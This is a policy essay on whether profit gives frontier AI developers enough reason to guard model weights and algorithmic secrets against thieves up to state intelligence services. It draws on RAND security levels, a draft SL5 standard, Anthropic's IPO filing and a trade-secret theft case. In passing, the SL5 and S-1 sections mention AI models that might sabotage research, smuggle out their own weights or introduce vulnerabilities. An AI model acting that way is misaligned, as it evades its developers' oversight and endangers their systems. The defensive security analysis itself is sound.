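# Profit as a reason to secure frontier AI models, and the level of protection at which it runs out

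## What can be stolen, who would steal it, and how protection is graded

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable of their time. Much of what these companies own is information: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods and design knowledge behind it). A copy of either can save a thief years of work and a great deal of money. Potential thieves range from hobbyist hackers to the intelligence services of large states.

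Security costs money and slows research, so developers have to decide how much to invest in it. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that concern for the wider public adds another once the models matter to national security. Whether the commercial motive is enough by itself depends on how much protection the models need and against whom. The field usually describes this with a scale from the same study, which also supplied most of its vocabulary.

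### Model weights

A language model turns text into answers using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer tuned during training. The weights are the product of all the computing power, data and engineering that go into a training run. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

A model's weights are stored as a file, in practice split into several pieces, and RAND puts the file's size in the terabytes for frontier models. It can be copied like any other file, and afterwards the owner still has the original and the model goes on serving customers.

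To use the copy, a thief needs two more things, according to RAND. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. The other is the model's architecture, meaning the structure into which the numbers fit. That is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, many more employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. Neither is much of an obstacle compared with training a model of the same quality from scratch. (A lone amateur might still struggle to find machines for a file of several terabytes. A state or a large company would not.)

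A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers use a closed model through an online service, where the developer can watch for misuse and shut accounts. Someone who steals the model's weights has the same control over it as someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on everyone. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further and says the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once the weights are open.

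Weights are easier to defend because they are large and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Employees can query or fine-tune a model through an interface that never gives them the weights. A developer can also limit the speed of the outgoing connection. At one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about eleven and a half days to copy out. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

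### Algorithmic secrets

Such a throttle does not protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are used in training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training run or make a finished model cheaper to operate.

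Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain in efficiency per year. A rival who obtains the methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stealing a training method is different in kind from stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief one particular model, which can be used immediately. A thief who takes a training method has nothing to run, but can apply it to every later generation of models if he has the computing power, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have gained no new model, but could have used it to make every future model more usable.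 The same secret can therefore be worth a great deal to a state with its own laboratories, but very little to a criminal gang unless it finds a buyer.

Secrets of this sort are also much harder to contain. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but methods are in code on developers' machines, in design documents, chat messages and management slides, and in researchers' heads. Many engineers need to know them to do their work. A valuable method can also be simple enough to leak in conversation, without any hacking. The attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models could leak through an overheard phone call or an employee who talks too freely at a party or conference. Participants in the RAND workshop on the subject ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting and coaxing people, as the most serious threat.

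### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives rough figures for the staff, time and money behind each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for algorithmic secrets. The last column of the table gives the security level that RAND matches to each class.

| Class | Comparable effort | Time | Budget up to | Who runs such operations | Level |
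|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
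| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, not countries. An intelligence service from one of the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer can therefore face an OC4 attack as part of a service's routine work, but will face an OC5 attack only if it is among the few targets a major state wants most.

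OC3 groups a gang that has a million dollars with a lone disgruntled researcher who has a valid login, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the measures overlap only in part. From OC4 upwards, budget is no longer a good guide to an attacker's strength, because these operations also draw on legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure that the state has already built.

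### Routes of attack

RAND counts 38 ways to get at model weights and groups them into nine categories. Four of these are familiar from ordinary computer crime: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, compromising the credentials of people with access, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Another category covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

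The remaining four involve more than hacking from a computer. The first is difficult access to data or networks, such as through wiretaps or the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The second is physical access, which ranges from planted devices to armed break-ins and military takeover. The third is access through suppliers, and the fourth is access through people, whom attackers can bribe, extort or place in a job. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes, including former employees and casual questioning.

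Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, because an attacker can reach the weights through either. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack routes probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals, rivals and its own staff can reasonably leave those eight out, and RAND suspects that many companies are not considering them.

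### Five levels of protection

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop most amateurs, and modern cloud services and ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication get a company much of the way there. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. It consists largely of applying good industry practice everywhere and keeping the weights on servers and off employees' laptops. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level.

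At SL3 the developer starts guarding against its own staff and anyone who might be impersonating them. Even authorised users can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and an elite outside team with access to the design and the code keeps testing the defences by trying to break in.

SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. Physical components limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With confidential computing, the chip shields the weights even while processing them. The company also vets its investors, periodically tests employees' integrity, and employs a security team that can find unknown software flaws before an attacker does.

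At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. Nobody may approach them unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, and executives receive personal protection. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to repair a critical system that has failed. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The higher levels are more expensive and also make the developer's work slower and less convenient.

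RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the matching attacker, but it describes an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attackers matched to that level. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because nobody had built the equipment a company would need to serve customers at that level. It expected that developers would need help from the national security community.

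These levels are estimates based on interviews with about thirty experts. The estimates are firmer for the lower levels, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is still useful for specifying which attacker a company intends to stop, but it is much less reliable for predicting that a company with every SL4 measure in place would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

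Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, alongside the levels for weights. The guiding principle is compartmentalisation, or splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 brings formal compartments and a ban on personal devices in AI research. ISL4 adds soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what employees publish. At ISL5 all work on the most sensitive methods happens at approved sites, some staff may have to live there, and nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Protecting what researchers know therefore requires restricting the researchers themselves, whereas a company can protect a file while leaving most of them alone.

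### What SL5 would have to withstand

RAND left SL5 as an outline. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed specification, still in draft. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and the access that a state has built up over decades.

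The draft covers sabotage as well as theft. Besides model weights, it protects research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to reverse-engineer a model. Thiergart and colleagues also list AI models that might sabotage research or smuggle out their own weights as a form of insider threat, although this first revision contains no measures aimed specifically at such models.

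The design starts from a network with no external connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, and the drafters admit that this may rule out training a model across several distant sites.

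Such a network supports development, training and internal use, but it is unsuitable for selling a chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a laboratory close to automating AI research. They argue that at that stage more of a model's economic value will come from research inside the company than from serving the public. If they are right, the commercial objection to isolation will weaken just as the models become most attractive to steal. The objection will still apply to a company that depends on online customers for its income.

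Nobody can buy SL5 protection today. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate it within six months of deciding to. Commercial AI chips still fall short of the requirements, and their threat models leave out physical attack. The drafters do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

### What the public record shows

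Very few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to an intelligence service.

The number of known thefts had not grown much by the autumn of 2026. Around 1 October, the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own systems on the outputs of American models. She was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.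 He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. In April, senators had asked nine companies similar questions, including whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The legislators presumably had to ask because they had no good public answer.

A later joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, suggests the same. It attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities "extracted from American models". None of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights, though it also has a classified annex.

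RAND's short list does not prove that the defences hold, because it would look much the same whether foreign services had stolen no frontier weights or several sets of them. Both cases on the list are leaks, which tend to become public. A spy has every reason to keep a theft secret, and the victim may not notice it because the original is still there. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

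## The claim that profit already drives strong security

One explanation for the short list of known thefts is that developers already guard their models well because it pays them to. People who believe this seldom write the reasoning out. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Model weights and algorithmic secrets are the most valuable things a frontier developer owns.
2. If someone stole them, the developer would lose much of that value.
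3. The developer knows this and has the money to pay for protection.
4. Protection bought against ordinary thieves also works against states, or can be scaled up until it does.

Conclusion: the market therefore supplies adequate security, and governments need not demand more.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of ways to make developers adopt better security, records a version of this claim as an argument against government intervention. In this version, developers already have market and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property and to limit the harm their models might do to society. Several leading companies have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to put them in place without government help. Mitch and colleagues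 doubt the argument, especially where the attacker is a highly capable state. They do not name anyone who makes it, and it is hard to find a developer, investor or official who defends all of it in public.

People who accept part of this claim are much easier to find than people who accept all of it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, grants in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that AI companies have "strong incentives" to protect their intellectual property. But he argues that these incentives are not enough, because much of the harm from a theft falls on others and because companies that spend heavily on security are at a disadvantage against rivals that spend less.

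Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and consist of a few lines of code. He said people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding, and he wanted the American government to help. Amodei had a strong financial reason to guard the secrets, but he was still not confident that his industry could keep them.

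### What there is to protect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, so the market now prices a company whose main business is frontier models. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes claims such as employees' stock options, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first trades were 34 per cent higher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put the company's value at that price at around $2 trillion, which matches the diluted count.

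Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the offering, which together equal roughly a fifth of the lower valuation. It also gets much of its computing power through contracts with cloud companies, so it does not own most of the machines its models run on. Investors are mainly paying for its models, its ability to make better ones, and the customers these attract.

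The share price combines all of these with the value of staff, reputation and access to scarce chips, which a thief cannot copy. It also doesn't show how much of the value lies in the weights of the models now on sale, which newer models soon replace.

Anthropic's recent results suggest that being ahead of rivals matters more than any particular model. Its revenue rose by about 47 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $16.96 billion. The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, treats this as a disappointment and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If that is right, knowing how to build the next model may be worth more to the company than the file containing the current one. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, some of whom hold the most valuable knowledge.

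Production cost is another way to value a model, and it has risen fast since 2023, when the more expensive of RAND's two examples cost nearly $200 million to train. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported from a draft prospectus that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion. It spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These totals include serving customers and running experiments, so no single training run cost nearly that much, but they show how much a competitor would have to spend to do the same work without stealing a model.

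The premise that weights and secrets are a developer's most valuable assets looks sound, though nobody has priced them separately from the people and computing power that make them useful.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November updated its accounts to include the third quarter. The filing has a long section on "risk factors", the things that might hurt an investor.

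Anthropic describes its model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also warns that outsiders have tried to copy its models by distillation and other means, which could let competitors launch similar products at lower cost. Finally, it warns that if it failed, or appeared to fail, to keep foreign states from accessing its technology, it could face regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business. This last risk supports the profit argument, because a theft could cost the company money even if the thief never sold anything.

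CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also names possible attackers, including states and the groups they sponsor, insiders with access to Anthropic's systems, people who might take a job there under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders might pressure into sharing data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also sees a danger in its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code. A misbehaving model could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems".

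The risk factor shows that Anthropic knows about the threat, but it is weak evidence of anything more. Companies must disclose their risks before they sell shares. Investors who lose money can sue if the company left out a serious risk, while listing an extra one has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is long even so, at 93 pages compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

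A prospectus can also understate a company's commitment to safety. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. A security budget would be better evidence than warnings, but the accounts of the filing in The Tech Portal, CBS News and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, give no figure for one.

### Whether developers can pay

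Anthropic could afford a large security budget. Its cash at the end of September was more than a hundred times the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation, though a state can do more than its budget suggests. In his essay for IFP, Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres built to SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford this too, but Nevo thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one without government support.

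But a security team that asks for a billion dollars competes with people who want to spend it on chips, which are expected to bring in revenue. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments already come to some $895.4 billion. Almost all of that money will go on computing power and infrastructure, and Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of it within twelve months. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

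Anthropic is also one of the richest developers. Mitch and colleagues worry that very strict security standards would favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market, which assumes that some developers could not easily pay for strong protection. The premise that developers can afford it therefore holds best for the few richest companies.

### A delayed training run

The strongest evidence in the filing is that Anthropic delayed pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) of a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

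That is a real sacrifice in a business where a few months of weaker models can hurt quarterly results. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The cost is hard to put in dollars because existing models kept selling during the pause, and the company may have made up some of the lost time later. Still, the sacrifice went well beyond a legal warning to investors.

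A defender of the profit argument can reasonably cite this case as evidence. Anthropic had a valuable asset, decided that its protection was too weak, and accepted a delay to fix it. But Anthropic evidently reached the point of training a new model before its safeguards were as strong as it thought the model needed, even though the commercial motive had existed for years.

It is also unclear how far profit motivated the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them on those matters. On the day of the stock market debut, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary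 to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", the Hindustan Times reported. He evidently expects business pressure to conflict with that promise at least some of the time. A company that cares about more than profit might delay a training run that a purely commercial rival would start on schedule.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek

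OpenAI is a clearer case of a commercial threat changing how a company protects itself. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. The company had started tightening security earlier, but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

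According to the newspaper, OpenAI let employees discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. The company kept much of its proprietary technology on computers cut off from other networks, and its systems could connect to the internet only with explicit approval. It also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, strengthened physical security at its data centres and hired more security staff.

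These are serious measures. The closed groups resemble RAND's formal compartments at ISL3, and blocking outgoing connections makes it harder to copy out weights. Yet none of them would have prevented what OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing, since distillation works through the same service that paying customers use. A scare about one kind of copying led OpenAI to spend money on defences against other kinds, including some that a foreign intelligence service would use. This supports the profit argument better than a case in which a company only fixed the weakness that had caused its loss.

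However, the trigger was a publicly available rival product. Customers could compare DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's, and investors could worry about the result. If an intelligence service quietly copied OpenAI's weights for its own use, OpenAI might lose no sales and see no new competitor to prompt a response.

### From thieves to states

Critics sometimes underrate the premise that protection against ordinary thieves also helps against states. By RAND's count, only eight of the 38 routes to model weights probably require state backing, and a company might have ordinary commercial reasons to close the other thirty. A state will also use a stolen password or an unpatched server if it finds one, because simple attacks let it save its rare and expensive tools for harder targets. Each such weakness that a developer fixes for its own reasons therefore makes a foreign intelligence service's work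 harder.

Personnel controls can also protect against both criminals and governments. A background check that exposes an applicant with a false identity is useful whether a criminal gang or a government sent him. Requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions hinders an employee under pressure from a foreign service as much as one who wants to sell secrets to a competitor. Anthropic's risk factors list state-sponsored hackers alongside insiders, and a company that plans for both at once may well buy some protection it would not need against criminals alone.

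It is also plausible that protection will scale up. A developer that already keeps its weights on a few guarded servers and has employees work through an interface has laid the groundwork for stricter controls. As its models become more valuable, it gains more from adding those controls, and its revenue may grow too. On this view, security will lag behind the threat for a while, but the commercial pressure that made the models valuable will eventually lead developers to pay for guarding them.

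A state can still use one of the eight remaining routes. It may also reopen some of the thirty closed ones by putting far more people and time into them than a criminal would. Although defences against criminals and against states overlap, a company that has stopped criminals may still be far from stopping a determined intelligence service.

### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone disputes that model weights and secrets are extremely valuable to their owners, and the richest developers know about the threat of theft and have money to spend on preventing it. People disagree about whether a theft would destroy much of that value, since the company would still have its original, and about how well defences against ordinary thieves work against states.

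Even if both of those premises were true, they would support only the claim that a developer will buy as much security as is worthwhile for the developer. Calling that amount "adequate" without qualification assumes that it is also enough for everyone else whom a theft could harm. Nevo accepts the commercial incentive but rejects that assumption. Mitch and colleagues leave it to policymakers to judge how far market incentives suffice, and make the choice between self-regulation and binding rules depend partly on the answer.

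## What a theft costs the company that is robbed

The second premise of the profit argument is that a theft would cost a developer much of what its weights and secrets are worth. Unlike most victims of theft, such as a jeweller who loses a diamond, a developer keeps its weights when a thief copies them. Its loss therefore depends on what the thief does with the copy, and it may lose a great deal later or nothing at all.

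### Value and loss

The value of a model to its developer is the profit the developer would lose without it. The private loss from a theft is the profit the developer would have made if nobody else had a copy, minus the profit it makes when somebody does, after paying to investigate the theft and repair its systems. This loss equals the model's value only if the copy makes the original worthless.

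A theft can cost a developer much less than the model is worth to it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year and costs $4 billion a year to run, which leaves $6 billion. If the developer lost the model altogether and had nothing to replace it, it would lose the whole $6 billion. Now suppose that a thief copies the model and sells access to it, taking 5 per cent of the developer's customers and forcing it to cut its prices by 10 per cent for the rest. Revenue falls to $8.55 billion and running costs fall to $3.8 billion, which leaves $4.75 billion. The theft has cost the developer $1.25 billion a year, or about a fifth of what the model is worth to it. Lower prices account for $950 million of that and lost customers for $300 million. If the thief had kept the copy private, the developer would have lost no sales.

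### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious use of a stolen model is to sell access to it. The thief, or a company that gets the file from him, puts the model online and can easily undercut the developer because it has no training costs to recover. The developer's income from subscriptions and business customers then falls, as in the example, because it loses customers and has to lower its prices.

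But anyone selling a stolen model needs a lot of computing power, a sales operation, and customers who will trust a supplier with a stolen product, and the developer can sue anyone it can reach. The developer's loss also depends on where the copy is sold. American developers restrict access to their models from China, so a copy sold only there would mostly take customers the developer wasn't serving, while one sold in Europe or the United States would take the developer's own customers.

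A rival laboratory can profit from stolen weights without offering the model to anyone. It can study how the model works, measure its own models against it, and use it to generate training data around the clock, with no supplier monitoring the use. This helps the rival catch up sooner, which puts the developer's income from later models at risk. The loss comes months after the theft and looks like ordinary competition. The developer's managers would see a weak quarter but could not tell how much of the rival's progress came from the stolen model.

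Criminals who cannot run a model of that size can still demand money for not publishing it. Paying a ransom adds an expense but does not reduce revenue, though the developer gets little in return because the thief can still keep a copy. Publication would reduce revenue, because anyone with enough hardware could then offer the model, and competition between hosts would push its price towards the cost of running it. The developer would lose most of its income from that model and some from its cheaper models that do similar work, but it would keep the customers who want something newer and better. Some business customers might also leave because the theft makes them doubt that the developer can protect their secrets.

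An intelligence service may want the model only for its own use, for example to search software for flaws or to read through intercepted messages. The developer then loses no revenue directly. The remaining costs are the regulatory and reputational ones that Anthropic described to investors, and they arise only if somebody discovers the theft. A developer that detects and reports such a theft can therefore end up poorer than one that never notices, although it learns which vulnerability to fix before the next attempt. The service might also give the weights to companies in its own country, which could then compete with the developer.

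So the second premise is true only of some thieves. A developer has a strong financial reason to fear those who would use the copy to compete for its customers, but little reason to fear those who would use it quietly.

### What a thief cannot copy

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it while customers, imitators and others in the industry profit. He argued that an invention hardly ever makes money by itself. The company also needs "complementary assets", such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service, and when the invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets.

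Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of an earlier article, opens with the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business to companies that had entered later, even though it still had its invention.

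Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets, such as the machines in a running-shoe factory, work for almost any product of their type. An asset is specialised if either it or the invention depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. The repair shops equipped for Mazda's rotary engine were cospecialised, because the engine needed them and they were of little use without it. A generic asset protects the inventor only when it is scarce, because otherwise anyone can hire it. Specialised assets take time to build, and an imitator without them may be unable to exploit what he has copied.

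A frontier developer's main complementary assets are computing power, customers, staff and the next model. Computing power is generic, because the same chips can run anyone's model. It is also scarce, which keeps out thieves who have none but doesn't hinder a large technology company or a state. Customers are harder to take, because many have built software around a particular model, signed contracts and trained their employees to use it.

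A model's weight file does not contain the staff's tacit knowledge, Teece's term for knowledge that people find hard to pass on except by demonstrating it. The most important asset may be the next model, and after the theft of one model the developer still has the organisation that is already working on its successor.

These assets explain why a developer could survive the theft of its best model. They protect it much less if the thief, or the company behind the theft, has the same assets. A large cloud company with its own data centres, business customers and AI researchers might lack only the model.

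How well the assets protect a company also depends on how mature its industry is. Teece argues that they matter little in an industry's early years, when companies compete over whose design is best, and become critical once a design has settled and companies compete on price. Frontier AI has features of both stages. Most developers build on the same basic architecture, and cheap models put pressure on expensive ones, but customers still move to a model that is noticeably better. As long as customers do this, the model is worth more relative to the assets around it, so a thief who steals it takes more from the company.

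Surveys of companies support much of this account. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) analysed a 1994 survey of research managers in American manufacturing. The managers estimated the share of their innovations for which each form of protection had worked during the previous three years. For new products, they put secrecy and lead time (being first and staying ahead) at just over 50 per cent each, and patents last among the main methods. For new production processes, they rated secrecy clearly highest. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time.

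The managers' answers on lead time also correlated with their answers on manufacturing, sales and service, so Cohen and colleagues treat these as a single strategy, separate from secrecy, and take the result as support for Teece. A company that relies on its lead can survive a theft that would ruin a company relying on one secret. The theft immediately ends secrecy for whatever was taken. It also shortens the owner's lead but may not eliminate it, and it leaves the sales force and service contracts intact.

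*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) gives more recent figures, drawn from US Census Bureau surveys between 2008 and 2015 that cover companies well beyond manufacturing. In information technology, 67 per cent of the surveyed firms called trade secrets somewhat or very important, compared with 44 per cent for patents. The answers confirm that secrecy is important, but the Census Bureau did not ask about lead time, so they do not show whether lead time matters as much as it did in 1994.

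None of these managers reported what it cost them when a secret got out. Cohen and colleagues also warn that their scale counts innovations without weighting them by value. A company might protect only a tenth of its innovations by secrecy and still get 90 per cent of its profits from that tenth. If a frontier developer's value is concentrated in a few methods, its average dependence on secrecy is a poor guide to how much one serious theft would harm it.

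### Stolen methods and stolen weights

Losing those methods may well cost the developer more than losing a model. The damage from a rival selling a stolen model fades as customers move to newer ones, but using a stolen method makes every model the rival trains afterwards a stronger competitor.

New methods have made the use of computing nearly three times as efficient each year. A rival whose methods are a year out of date could steal the newer ones and get roughly as much from $1 billion of computing as it previously got from $3 billion. The developer still has its methods, and its own costs don't rise, but it is no longer the only company that can use them. It loses some of the extra profit it could have made while rivals were still paying about three times as much for the same result.

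Such a theft is also harder to notice from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods leave no visible trace in a finished model, while others, such as the general idea of training models to reason step by step, are easy to spot and reverse-engineer. A rival that used a stolen method that leaves no trace would still have trained its own weights. It could sell its model openly in every market, including those where selling stolen weights would lead to legal action.

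For a thief who has machines but no serious research team to apply a method, however, the weights are the more valuable thing to steal, and their theft is the bigger threat to the developer's sales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks before they become obsolete or someone else discovers them independently. If three laboratories were about to find the same trick, a thief who took it from one of them would save very little time. Stealing the weights can also give the thief some of the methods used to make them, because weights can reveal part of that know-how.

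Losing methods is probably worse for a developer than losing weights when the thief works for a well-equipped competing laboratory and nobody else is close to finding the methods. With most other thieves, losing the weights costs the developer more. Amodei's figure of $100 million for some secrets doesn't show which loss is larger, because it describes what a secret is worth, not how much of that value its owner would lose in a theft.

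### A theft with a measured price

Nobody has published a dollar figure for the damage from a theft of frontier weights. The best-documented comparison comes from another industry. American Superconductor (AMSC), a US company, made software that regulated the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Its customer Sinovel, one of China's leading turbine makers, had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services.

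In 2011 Sinovel persuaded the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to join it and bring AMSC's turbine software with him. On 7 March he secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Having the code meant Sinovel could drop its orders from AMSC (IndustryWeek, *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets*, 2018). It put the software into turbines without paying for it.

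When prosecutors charged Sinovel in 2013, they put AMSC's loss at more than $800 million, according to the Justice Department's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*. A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and the court found at sentencing that the losses exceeded $550 million. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half its worldwide workforce, according to the department's announcement of the sentence, *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets*. An official announcing the conviction said that Sinovel had "nearly destroyed an American company", according to the department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

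These figures overlap and should not be added together. The $800 million was mostly revenue AMSC expected, part of which it would have had to spend on making the goods. The fall in its share price largely reflects investors' view of the same lost business. The court's figure of $550 million is the most useful, because a judge arrived at it after a trial. Sinovel was to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of that loss.

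The theft of AMSC's source code nearly ruined the company, even though AMSC still had the code. The thief, Sinovel, had every complementary asset that AMSC lacked, including factories, turbines and customers. AMSC had also depended on orders from Sinovel, its biggest customer, which no longer needed AMSC once it had the code.

That is about as bad as trade secret theft gets, and prosecutors are more likely to pursue cases where the damage is large and easy to prove. A frontier developer with many thousands of customers is far less exposed than a supplier that depends so heavily on one contract. The case shows that copying can destroy most of a company's value even when the company still has the original. But it gives no reason to expect a loss that large when the thief is an intelligence service that was never a customer and has nothing to sell.

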